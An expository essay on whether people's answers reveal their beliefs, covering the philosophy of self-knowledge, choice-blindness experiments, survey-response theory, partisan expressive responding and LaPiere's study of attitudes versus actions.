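The full model also accounts for what the student can see from each point, how he revises his beliefs when he sees it, and the effort of each step. It assumes that he usually does what is best for him but sometimes makes a mistake. To test the model, Baker and colleagues had 16 people watch 73 scenes and rate how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far space. The correlation between the model's results and people's average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

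They removed some assumptions to find out which ones mattered. In one version, the student always knew where every truck was. The correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and to about zero for beliefs, which is unsurprising because that model doesn't allow false beliefs. In another version, walking took no effort, and the correlations were 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. If walking takes no effort, the student may as well look behind the building whatever he expects to find there, so we can infer very little about his beliefs from his going to look.

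A much cruder model ignored beliefs and desires and predicted people's ratings from the direction the student moved. It matched their judgements about his beliefs almost as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77, but did worse on his desires, at 0.62. The belief ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that people reason as the full model does. A second experiment, in which 176 people saw only someone's path and had to work out where three food carts were, provides better evidence. The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91, and the crude model's was 0.61.

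These figures measure how well the model predicts what people think about the student. They can't measure whether people are right about his beliefs, because he was a triangle on a screen and had none. The researchers left out five of their original 78 scenes because the movements in them made no sense for a rational agent. They warn that we may expect others to be rational in situations where people plan poorly.

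The model is also limited to the explanations its designers gave it. A real student might have walked round the building to finish a phone call and taken the same path. An observer couldn't work this out from the trucks, but the student could tell her if she asked.

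## Does asking people what they believe report a belief or create one?

Suppose an observer stops the student on his way round the building and asks, "Do you believe the Mexican truck is there today?" He may have expected it all along, in which case the belief he reports helps explain his walk. Or he may have set off without thinking about it, and concluded that the truck was there only when she asked, because it is Tuesday and the truck usually comes on Tuesdays. He would sincerely answer "yes" in both cases.

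In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans described how people answer questions about what they believe. If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I think about armies, alliances and governments, exactly as I would if asked whether there will be one. I don't inspect my own mind. Evans claimed that, in general, I can find out whether I believe something by doing whatever I would do to find out whether it is true. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency", because I seem to look straight through my belief at the thing it is about.

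The two questions still have different subjects, and their answers can differ. If I have no idea whether there will be a war, I should say "I don't know" when asked whether there will be one and "No" when asked whether I believe there will be one. Evans also overstated his point by writing as if I had to think about the world to find out what I believe. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, points out that she might instead remember telling a friend that morning that she feared a war was coming, and conclude that she believes it.

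### Deciding or inferring

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) tries to explain how thinking about armies can tell me whether I believe there will be a war. Moran distinguishes theoretical questions about oneself, which a person answers by discovering a fact already there, from deliberative ones, which she answers by making up her mind. "I don't know what I want" can express either kind. Someone who says it over a menu is usually still choosing, while someone who says it to a therapist may suspect she has hidden a desire from herself. Moran thinks that when I am asked whether I believe there will be a war, I normally treat the question as the deliberative one, "What am I to believe?" To believe something is to take it to be true, so I answer by considering whether there will be a war.

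Moran means that I treat my beliefs as answerable to reasons, not that I can believe whatever I like or that all my beliefs come from careful deliberation. He regards transparency as a demand of rationality, which people sometimes fail to meet. Someone who could learn about her beliefs only by watching her own behaviour might have to say, "I believe it's raining, but it isn't." Both halves could be true, but she could hardly think the whole sentence without strain. The philosopher Victoria McGeer similarly holds that people have authority about their own states of mind because they help to make those states what they are. She calls this "maker's knowledge". A baker has something like it when she knows, without tasting her cake, that it contains ginger.

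Alex Byrne gives a simpler explanation in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). He thinks I look for a fact about the world and then infer a fact about myself. From "There will be a third world war" I infer "I believe that there will be a third world war." Whenever I draw this inference, its conclusion is true, because I cannot reason from a premise without believing it. This is so even though the argument looks terrible, since many things are true that I do not believe. The conclusion is true even if the premise is false. A man who expects to meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so has no good reason to expect it, but he is right that he believes it. The method works only for one's own beliefs. If I inferred from "There will be a third world war" that my neighbour believed it, I would often be wrong.

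David Barnett objects in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief* that an inference can be reliable without giving the person who makes it a justified conclusion. This objection matters for a theory of self-knowledge, but less for a listener, who only needs the answer to be right.

Byrne also objects that Moran focuses too much on people who are still making up their minds. Byrne knows that he believes Barack Obama was born in Hawaii because he recalls that Obama was born there, without weighing any evidence. Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, makes a similar objection about beliefs that people did not form by deliberating. Both seem to be right about the Hawaii and Kabul examples. Moran's description fits better when somebody considers for the first time whether a president will win re-election. People answer questions both by recalling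 and by deliberating, and the listener usually cannot tell which they have done.

### Before the question and after it

Gertler compares the transparent method with answering the question "Are your toes wiggling?" by trying to wiggle them, succeeding, and saying yes. My answer is true by the time I give it, but it does not tell anyone whether my toes were wiggling when I was asked. Judging is also an act, so if someone asks whether I believe it is raining, and I look out of the window and say yes, I may have had no view about the weather until I looked. Byrne accepts this, and says he never proposed that people could discover what they used to believe by examining new evidence.

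A sincere answer can therefore be good evidence of what somebody believes from now on but poor evidence of what she believed before. Suppose a council officer asks 100 villagers whether their footbridge is safe. Forty already think it is, ten already think it isn't, and fifty have never considered it. If those fifty go and look, and forty of them decide it is safe, the officer will hear "yes" from eighty people. All eighty now believe it, but only forty did before she came. The answers will help her predict who would use the bridge next week, but they would mislead her about why people used it last winter.

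She could ask the villagers to answer before they look. Gertler thinks we have to do this to find out what we already believed. Most adults have never wondered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but they can say at once that there are none, using what they already know about astronauts and gravity. Gertler compares looking first to a diner who is asked whether he can tell from a mirror who is sitting behind him, and who turns round to check. He will get the name right, but he won't have shown whether he could tell from the mirror.

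Thinking about a question can change what a person believes, even when she uses only what she already knows. Gertler imagines Lucy, who has long expected to marry her partner, Schroeder. On a day when Lucy is worried about money, someone asks her about their future. She thinks of Schroeder's poor prospects as a pianist and says she doubts that they will ever marry. Gertler based the case loosely on studies by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, who examined how people's feelings about a partner change when they think about why they feel that way. The reasons that come to mind tend to be plausible and easy to put into words, but they may not be the ones that produced the feeling. People then often shift their attitude to be closer to the reasons they have just given.

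Lucy's answer is wrong about what she believed at breakfast, but it will be right about what she believes next month if she stands by it. Moran says that a person who announces an intention gives her listener a very good reason to expect something, provided she is not a liar or too prone to change her mind. The same is true of beliefs, but Lucy may well go back to expecting to marry Schroeder once she has paid the rent.

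### How far this answers Marcel

If Evans is right, a person can learn whether she believes that God exists by thinking about suffering, the order of nature and other people's testimony. She does not first need to interpret her own past, or to take the inventory on which Marcel could not find his belief in God. Moran also agrees with part of what Marcel said. He holds that a person who avows a belief commits herself rather than merely describing herself, and he calls conditions such as pride "orientations of the person" rather than separate particles inside her.

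But a person can conclude that something is true and still not live by it. Gertler's example is Nick, whose family taught him that spilling salt brings bad luck unless one immediately drops a pinch over one's shoulder. As an adult he knows this is superstition, and if someone asks whether he believes it, he considers the evidence and firmly says no. Yet whenever he spills salt, he feels a sense of doom and reaches for a pinch. He could learn more about himself by imagining a spill and noticing how he feels, without considering whether spilling salt is dangerous. Gertler thinks he believes that spilling salt is unlucky and may also believe that it is harmless.

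A woman who is persuaded by an argument for God's existence but goes on living exactly as before may be in Nick's position. Moran recognizes that such splits occur, and discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop but knows his own record. If the gambler thinks only about his reasons for stopping, he ignores what he is like. But he treats his resolution as a forecast about somebody else if he thinks only about his record. He has to take both points of view, as did Marcel's visitor, who promised the invalid that he would come back.

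Transparency gives Marcel a good answer about belief-that in ordinary cases but does little to answer his question about belief-in. Vidal (2019) argues in *El autoconocimiento de las creencias* that the method can fail even for belief-that. A self-deceived person may deliberate, come to believe that she believes the conclusion, and still not believe it. Her sincere answer would then be wrong about both her past and future beliefs.

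### Why did you choose that one?

When an interviewer asks people why they gave an answer, they can usually offer a reason. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that these reasons are often wrong. In their best-known example, 52 shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the researchers suggested that position had affected the choice, nearly everybody denied it.

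Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that lead to their choices. They suggested that people explain a choice much as a stranger would, by asking what would plausibly cause someone to make it. For example, a shopper knows that people prefer well-made stockings, so she says she chose hers because they are better made.

When she says that the pair on the right is better made, she probably does believe it, even though she may be wrong about the stockings and about why she chose them. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is about the causes of judgements, and people can report a judgement correctly without knowing what caused it. For example, I may be sure that Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan and have no idea who told me.

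Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several studies by Nisbett and his associates used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of these studies, which Nisbett conducted with Nancy Bellows, found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data if researchers combine them with other evidence. The stocking study is also limited because it reveals a pattern across a group of shoppers, but not which of them the stockings' position swayed.

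### The switched photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table, but for three of the pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other one. For some pairs, he also asked participants to explain their choice.

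Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 per cent. Including the cases they claimed in later interviews to have noticed, the researchers put the total at no more than 26 per cent. Participants noticed no more often when the two faces were very different than when they were fairly similar. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but even when the faces were also dissimilar, they spotted no more than 27 per cent of the switches at the time. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed such a switch.

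Most of them easily explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others still fitted the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the switched photograph.

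These participants seem to have used Evans's method on a question it does not suit. The experimenter had asked why they chose a face, and to answer that they needed to remember making the choice. Looking at the face is a good way to find out what is attractive about it, so their answers may have been true of the photograph in front of them.

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, on which people usually make up their reasons and truthful reports are the exception. The experiment does not establish this, because when nobody switches the photographs, a person is looking at the face she chose, and what she likes about it now may well be what she liked about it then. The experiment does show that a listener cannot pick out the false explanations by how fluent or confident they sound.

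Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues used jams and teas instead of the usual laboratory pictures. People chose between two jams or two teas, and the researchers then switched them. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

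A preference for a face or a jam, however, is not a belief that something is true. The participant mistakenly believes that she chose this photograph, and she has excellent evidence for that belief because the experimenter has just handed her the photograph. When she says "I chose her", she reports her belief accurately.

### Defending the opposite opinion

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, came closer to testing belief by switching people's stated opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

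The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came away, uncovering a new set of statements. Two of the statements the participant then read aloud meant the opposite of the originals, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted", for example. The participant's ratings stayed in place. The experimenter stated the apparent opinion ("so you do agree that ...?") and asked the participant to explain it.

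Participants corrected a little under half of the reversed statements, usually saying they must have misread the question. But 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters read the transcripts, with any mention of the rating removed, and agreed unanimously that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger views on a statement corrected it more often, yet those who had chosen 1 or 9 still missed 31 per cent of the reversals. Participants who said they generally held strong moral opinions did no better than the rest. Politically active people did better with issues in the news than with general principles.

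Politeness among the participants is unlikely to explain most of the result. Hall and colleagues tried to make correction easy, since anyone can tick the wrong end of a scale, and they told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked whether anyone had felt that something was wrong, participants who wanted to save face had good reason to say yes.

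It is harder to say what the participants believed. Some may have had no opinion and ticked a number because the form required one, as people do in surveys. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half the Swedish population has no real attitude to the most prominent moral issues of the day. They are equally reluctant to call the scale meaningless, because researchers use similar scales everywhere. But a participant who saw her own mark beside a statement had good evidence that she had agreed with it a few minutes earlier. Most people know arguments on both sides of a question like surveillance, and she may simply have recalled the ones that fitted her mark. Nobody gave her a clean form afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether she had changed her mind or had only defended an answer she took to be hers.

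Later researchers did ask again. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), 54 people watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The experimenters secretly altered some of the answers, discussed them with the participants, and then had the participants fill in a second questionnaire. Most of those who had not noticed the changes then described the event in line with the altered answers. Because the questions were about plain matters of fact, the discussion appears to have produced new beliefs about what happened in the film. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) likewise note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that, within seconds of accepting a rejected option as their own choice, people sometimes come to prefer it.

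The change is not always so large. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) repeated the trick with political statements in Argentina. Participants again defended answers they had not given, but they were less confident in these than in their real answers, even when they had not noticed the switch. They also did not change how they intended to vote.

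## How much do survey answers tell us about what people believe?

Hall and colleagues asked people in the park about real policies. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues had interviewers ask Americans whether they favoured repealing a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion when the interviewer did not mention the possibility of having none. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

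Nobody could have had a view of the fictitious Public Affairs Act before the interview, but people's answers may still have reflected attitudes they already had. A man who distrusts the government might assume from the name that the Act gave officials more power, and say that it should be repealed. We can learn from his answer how he feels about government, but a newspaper would be wrong to report it as opposition to a law. When a law is real but obscure, pollsters count people who guess what it does together with people who have read about it.

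### Guessing twice

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, estimated how many people make up their answers without having to ask about an invented law. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them changed sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart. The answers typically matched just as well, so people did not seem to be gradually changing their minds.

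Converse proposed that some people had a fixed opinion and the rest had none and guessed at random. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and 30 change their answer. Someone who guesses both times is as likely to repeat an answer as to change it, so about 30 of the people who did not change should also be guessers. That makes about 60 guessers and 40 people with a fixed opinion.

A third interview can test whether the 30 people who switched sides had changed their minds or were guessing. Most should stay on their new side if they had changed their minds, but about half should switch again if they were guessing. Converse found that answers to a highly abstract question about the role of government fitted the guessing model. He concluded that large parts of the electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that politicians had fought over for years.

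Other political scientists, including Christopher Achen, replied that the questions were at fault. Suppose a woman has always wanted slightly more government spending than there is now. An interviewer asks her to choose a point on a seven-point scale whose points have no clear meaning, and she chooses 4 one year and 5 the next. Her opinion has stayed the same, but she has fitted it to the scale differently. Random errors of this kind would also make answers four years apart match as well as answers two years apart. The interviews are therefore consistent with many people having no opinion, but also with most people having a stable opinion that the survey measures badly.

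### Whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both accounts. They pointed out that Converse had intended his model only for very abstract issues. They also objected that "measurement error" explained little, because nobody had said what the error consisted of, though by every estimate it made up half or more of the variation in answers to a typical question. In their own examples, interviewers asked the same Americans in January and June 1980 about relations with Russia and about government services. Only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 per cent would have done so by chance.

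Zaller and Feldman suggested that most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues. Like Tourangeau, they thought that people answer from whatever comes to mind. In their account, the answer is an average of the reasons a person thinks of when asked, and recent thoughts are more likely to come to mind. Suppose that four fifths of a woman's thoughts about welfare favour more spending. If she answers from one thought picked at random each time, the probability that she gives the same answer in two interviews is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If she considers three thoughts and goes with the majority, the probability rises to 0.81. This would explain why people who know more about politics tend to give steadier answers, since they have more thoughts about each issue.

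The theory also explains why question order matters. In a Cold War experiment, researchers asked half of a sample whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, and 37 per cent said yes. They first asked the other half whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Most said yes, and 73 per cent of this half then agreed to admit communist reporters. The first question presumably made them think about fairness. Many Americans disliked communists but also thought both countries should follow the same rule. They may never have had to decide which mattered more until an interviewer asked, so neither figure should be treated as the real one.

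Zaller and Feldman used a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. The questions were about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Before answering a question, some people had to say what each part of it brought to mind. About three quarters of them mentioned considerations on both sides of an issue or showed some other sign of being torn. One teacher said emphatically in May that the government should spend more, because schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention schools.

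People whose remarks over the two interviews all pointed the same way usually gave the same answer twice. On job guarantees, for example, 91 per cent did so in the half of the survey that asked for their thoughts after they answered. Only half of the people with evenly divided remarks did, but there were just seven of them. Signs of conflict within a single interview hardly predicted whether someone would change sides. The teacher sounded certain both times, so an interviewer who met her only once would have had no reason to doubt that her view was settled.

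The remarks that people made after answering matched their answers much better than the remarks they made beforehand, with an average correlation of about 0.7 compared with 0.4. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of the difference to mistakes in classifying the remarks. But the experiments with switched photographs and altered questionnaires suggest that some people may have been making up reasons to suit the answer they had just given. The remarks made beforehand are therefore better evidence that people's thoughts led to their answers.

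These were mostly questions about what the government should do. A factual belief, such as that Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan, does not depend on a balance of reasons in this way. Zaller also came to think that the book in which he developed the theory, though still sound at its core, had neglected opinions that politicians cannot easily shape and that people may be unable to put into words when an interviewer asks. A survey can therefore miss opinions that people have, as well as record ones they do not have.

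An answer can also depend on who is asking. Zaller and Feldman describe two newspaper polls from 1986. The *New York Times* found that 37 per cent of black Americans approved of President Reagan, and shortly afterwards the *Washington Post* found that 23 per cent did. The *Post* had used black interviewers, who told people that the study was about the attitudes of black Americans. The percentages are consistent with two explanations for the difference. Some people may have hidden their approval to avoid embarrassment. Others may have been unsure what they thought of Reagan, and judged him more by his record on race because the interviewer had made them think about it.

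### The emptier photograph

People may also give an answer they know to be false because it supports their side, which political scientists call expressive responding. It is hard to detect because most false statements about politics are ones somebody could sincerely believe. Researchers had an unusually good chance to detect it in January 2017, when President Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Aerial photographs showed far more people at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009.

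Schaffner and Luks (2017) surveyed 1,388 American adults within days of Donald Trump's inauguration for *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*. They showed half of them uncaptioned photographs of the crowds at Trump's inauguration and Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked, "Which photo has more people?" Obama's crowd was clearly larger, but 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of people who had not voted.

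We can use the non-voters to estimate how many people chose the wrong photograph through carelessness. If Trump voters were about as careless, roughly 12 in 100 of them picked the emptier photograph for some other reason. Schaffner and Luks think they did it to support Trump. A few may have wanted to provoke the pollster because the question annoyed them. Either way, they didn't believe that the emptier space held more people.

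The other half of the sample had to say which photograph was from which inauguration. Here 41 per cent of Trump voters were wrong, compared with 8 per cent of Clinton voters and 21 per cent of non-voters. The 26-point gap between this 41 per cent and the 15 per cent on the other question is not a reliable measure of how many Trump voters sincerely thought he had drawn the bigger crowd. Some people had never seen the photographs and had to guess, and it was natural for them to guess in favour of the man they had voted for. More people may also have cheered on this question, because cheering is easier when the answer is not obvious.

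Schaffner and Luks later published the experiment as *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018). PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) reports that when Ross and Levy repeated it some years later, more Republicans than Democrats again chose the wrong photograph, although the effect was smaller. The result is convincing because the question was so easy, but that also means we can't use it to estimate how often people answer harder questions to support their party rather than to say what they believe.

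### Paying for the right answer

One way to discourage cheering is to pay people for correct answers. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked Americans about economic facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. In 2004, 618 people completed the survey, and a randomly chosen group received $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people completed a similar survey, and some of them received $2 for each correct answer. A time limit on each question made it harder to look up the answer.

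George W. Bush was president both times, so Republicans could flatter their party by overstating how well the economy was doing, and Democrats could do so by understating it. Among partisans who weren't paid for correct answers, 39.6 per cent of answers were wrong in the direction that suited their party, and 28.1 per cent were wrong in the other direction. Prior and colleagues use the difference, 11.5 percentage points, as their measure of partisan bias. Among those paid for correct answers, it was 6.1 points.

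The effect of payment is uncertain, since the fall of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.6. But *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found a very similar effect with different questions and samples. In its experiments, payment reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half.

There are two ways to understand these results. Suppose a Democrat in 2008 says that unemployment is 9 per cent when nobody is paying her, but would say 5 per cent, which is about right, if a correct answer earned her $2. She may have known the figure all along and said 9 to make Bush look bad, in which case the money persuaded her to report a belief she already had. Or she may have had no figure in mind, thought of Bush, assumed that things must be bad, and said 9 because it seemed true. Her unpaid answer was then sincere. The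 money would have made her think for longer, and she might have remembered that her cousin had found work quickly and decided on 5, a belief she formed because of the payment.

Prior and colleagues accept that some people may give partisan answers they don't believe and that others may reason carelessly in favour of their party, which Bullock and colleagues call "congenial inference". The difference matters because a person who reasons this way in a survey may also do so outside it. According to *Expressive Survey Responding*, partisan answers, if sincere, suggest that party leaders can easily manipulate their followers and that voters cannot judge a government by its results.

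In the surveys by Prior and colleagues, people who knew a lot about politics gave more partisan answers than others when there was no reward for accuracy. With a reward, that difference disappeared, while people who knew little answered much as before. This seems to favour the view that people were holding back what they knew. But knowledgeable people also have more to reason from once they make an effort, so the pattern fits careless reasoning too.

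Bullock and colleagues also tested paying people for admitting that they did not know. If a correct answer pays $1 and "Don't know" pays 25 cents, anyone who thinks her best guess has less than a 25% chance of being right will earn more on average by choosing "Don't know". The gap between the parties shrank further. This suggests that many of the partisan answers that remained when only correct answers earned money were guesses, and that the people who gave them often knew they were guessing. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Democrats and Republicans firmly believe different facts.

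In the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues also told one group that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could, and offered them no money. Partisan bias was 3.4 points in this group and 3.8 points among people who were paid, compared with 9.9 points among people who received neither the appeal nor the money. The appeal costs nothing, so any survey could use it. It also seems to avoid some of the trouble Danz and colleagues found when people tried to work out what a reward formula favoured. Both methods seemed about half as effective when the question mentioned President Bush, although a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

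Payment also rewards people for giving the answer the researcher will mark as correct. Someone who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures can earn $2 by giving the official figure and keep her own opinion. The gap between the parties' answers would shrink even though people like her had not revealed what they believed. The free appeal has the same weakness, because it told people that the researchers wanted to know whether government statistics were reaching the public.

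A post on Econlib (2013) objected that real elections are much more like the survey without payment. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses nothing by relying on a flattering mistake. Her unpaid answer may be a better guide to how she will vote, even if a dollar would change it. Prior and colleagues reply that people may draw on unwelcome facts when they vote, even if they would not admit them to an interviewer. They leave the question of how often this happens to future research.

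### When few people believe something

Careless answers matter most when a belief is rare. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether the moon landings were faked, and 3 per cent of them think so and always say yes. That is 30 people. Of the other 970, suppose that 4 per cent say yes carelessly, because they misread the question or were clicking through it without paying attention. That adds about 39 people, so the pollster counts 69 and reports that 7 per cent of the public believe the landings were faked. The share of the yes answers that come from believers is

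0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.04) ≈ 0.44.

More than half of the people who said yes do not believe the landings were faked. If the pollster compares them with everyone else, she will mostly be describing careless people. She may conclude, for example, that people who think the landings were faked are unusually likely to say they own a submarine. The same carelessness would hardly matter if half the public held the belief, because about 96 per cent of the yes answers would come from believers. The rate of careless answers in this example is plausible, since 3 per cent of the non-voters in Schaffner and Luks's survey chose the emptier photograph.

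Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Questions about conspiracy theories are especially open to it, because they often state the theory and ask whether the person agrees. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts asked such questions in the United States and China. They estimated that the bias had raised the apparent number of believers by up to 50 per cent, which would turn a true figure of 10 per cent into 15. They also found that people with stronger ideological views were more prone to it, so a survey can make conspiracy theories seem more closely tied to ideology than they are.

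The pollster can reduce this bias by balancing her questions. She might ask half the sample whether the landings were faked and the other half whether they were real. Or she could ask everyone, "Did astronauts land on the moon, or did the government fake it?", which gives people no single statement to agree with. But balancing does not help with people who answer at random, because some of them will choose the wrong answer however she words the question. To estimate how many there are, she could add a question that no attentive person would get wrong. The photographs served as such a question for people who did not care about Trump.

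She could also ask the same people again a month later. If carelessness in one interview were independent of carelessness in the other, only one or two of the 970 would say yes both times, and about 95 per cent of the people who said yes twice would be believers. This works much less well if the same people agree with everything in every survey. In the worst case, all 39 would say yes again, and she would learn nothing new. She would do better to reverse the statement in the second interview, since someone who agreed in March that the landings were faked and in April that they were real is probably not a believer.

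### How sure, and for how long?

Even when someone has read the question carefully and answers sincerely, a yes can mean anything from a faint suspicion to complete certainty. Researchers can also ask how sure she is. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, did this with questions that many people answer incorrectly, on topics such as climate change, the side effects of vaccines and the number of deaths from Covid-19. He also looked at whether people gave the same answers when asked again.

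Graham found that when people said they were 100 per cent certain of a falsehood, their answers still changed substantially over time. People who firmly believed it should have given the same answer again, so this casts doubt on the frequent reports, based on surveys like these, that millions of people are firmly misinformed. Graham concluded that people who claimed to be very sure of a wrong answer had usually inferred it from a mistaken assumption, and that people who were less sure were close to guessing blindly.

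People can be certain of something they have never really thought about. A man asked for the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" with complete confidence, because it is the largest Australian city he can think of and he assumes that capitals are large. A month later he remembers something about Canberra and gives that answer instead. Like the villagers who had never thought about their footbridge, he probably formed his belief about Sydney when he heard the question, so he had no mistaken belief for an earlier campaign to correct.

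Asking people how sure they are therefore helps to identify blind guesses, but someone who claims to be certain may still not have a settled belief. Asking the same question again is a better test of whether a belief lasts. A changed answer can still have more than one explanation, as it did in the argument between Converse and his critics. The person may have learned something, or may have understood the question differently the second time. However, if people often misunderstood such questions, we would expect their answers to be unstable on every topic, and there is at least one important exception where answers are stable.

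In a survey by Fahey in February 2022, 57 per cent of 1,496 Republicans endorsed the statement that Donald Trump was the legitimate winner of the 2020 presidential election. Graham and Yair (2023) found evidence against the suspicion that many of them were cheering, as some Trump voters had about the photographs. People who confidently believed the election had been stolen kept to that belief over time. This was not true of most of the false political beliefs that researchers had measured, including Trump's earlier claim that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Graham and Yair concluded that people believed the claim about 2020 unusually sincerely. They also found people who thought it was probably true without fully accepting it, and Fahey's 57 per cent may include some of these.

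Graham and Yair describe expressive responding as a matter of degree. Researchers have found strong evidence of it on some topics and none on others, so we can't assume that a result about photographs of a crowd also holds for a disputed election. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025) add in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* that researchers have paid little attention to whether the same answer means the same thing at different times. For instance, people might answer to show support for their party more often in October of an election year than in the following spring.

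A stable answer may still be cheering rather than belief, because a loyal supporter can repeat the same false claim every month. Paying people for correct answers is a poor way to check when they disagree about who should judge the answers. A researcher who offered a dollar for naming the true winner of the 2020 presidential election would have to rely on the official result, so somebody who was certain that the result was fraudulent could still say "Biden" to get the dollar.

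## What does a person believe whose actions contradict their answers?

The American sociologist Richard LaPiere compared people's answers with what they had already done. From 1930 to 1932 he travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, when the law restricted Chinese immigration and hostile stereotypes were common. They stopped at 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and at 184 restaurants and cafés. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of university lecture slides on LaPiere's 1934 paper "Attitudes vs. Actions", only one of the 251 places turned them away, a "rather inferior auto-camp" in LaPiere's words. He thought 72 of the restaurants and cafés had treated them better than ordinary customers.

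Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" He got 128 replies, of which 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. He also wrote to places the couple had not visited, and 113 of the 128 that replied said no, so the visits can't explain the refusals. About half of the places he had visited never answered, but at least 117 had served the couple and then written that they would not accept Chinese guests.

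LaPiere concluded that a questionnaire obtains "only a verbal reaction to an entirely symbolic situation". The reaction may indicate what someone would do in the real situation, but it is not guaranteed to. He thought researchers should use questionnaires only for matters that stay symbolic, such as predicting votes from political opinions.

LaPiere defined a social attitude as a pattern of behaviour in certain social situations. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, therefore argue that people have misread him as finding a gap between attitudes and behaviour. On his definition, the gap was between people's true attitudes, which were tendencies to act, and what a questionnaire measures, so a hotelier who welcomed the couple had a tolerant attitude, whatever he later wrote. Someone who defined attitudes as considered opinions could say instead that most of the hoteliers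 were prejudiced but did not act on it, and the figures do not show which description is right.

### What the letters measured

LaPiere's critics doubted that the letters and the visits measured the same thing in the same people. A waiter or desk clerk had usually served the couple, but the owner or manager probably answered the letter. If so, many of the contradictions were between different people at the same business. Opinions could also have changed in the six months between the visit and the letter, though it is unlikely that so many changed in the same direction.

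Another objection is that LaPiere, a white professor, was with the couple, but 31 places served them when he was not there. It probably mattered more that the couple were charming and well dressed and spoke English without a foreign accent. The psychologist Icek Ajzen and his colleagues pointed out in 1970 that the letter had not described such guests. An owner who read "members of the Chinese race" may have imagined people who fitted his stereotype rather than the couple his clerk had let in.

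Turning someone away in person is also harder than refusing a hypothetical guest by letter, and an owner with a half-empty hotel needs the money. He could dislike having Chinese guests, intend to refuse them, and still give way when two of them were standing at the desk. He would then have reported his intention honestly in the letter but been wrong about what he would do.

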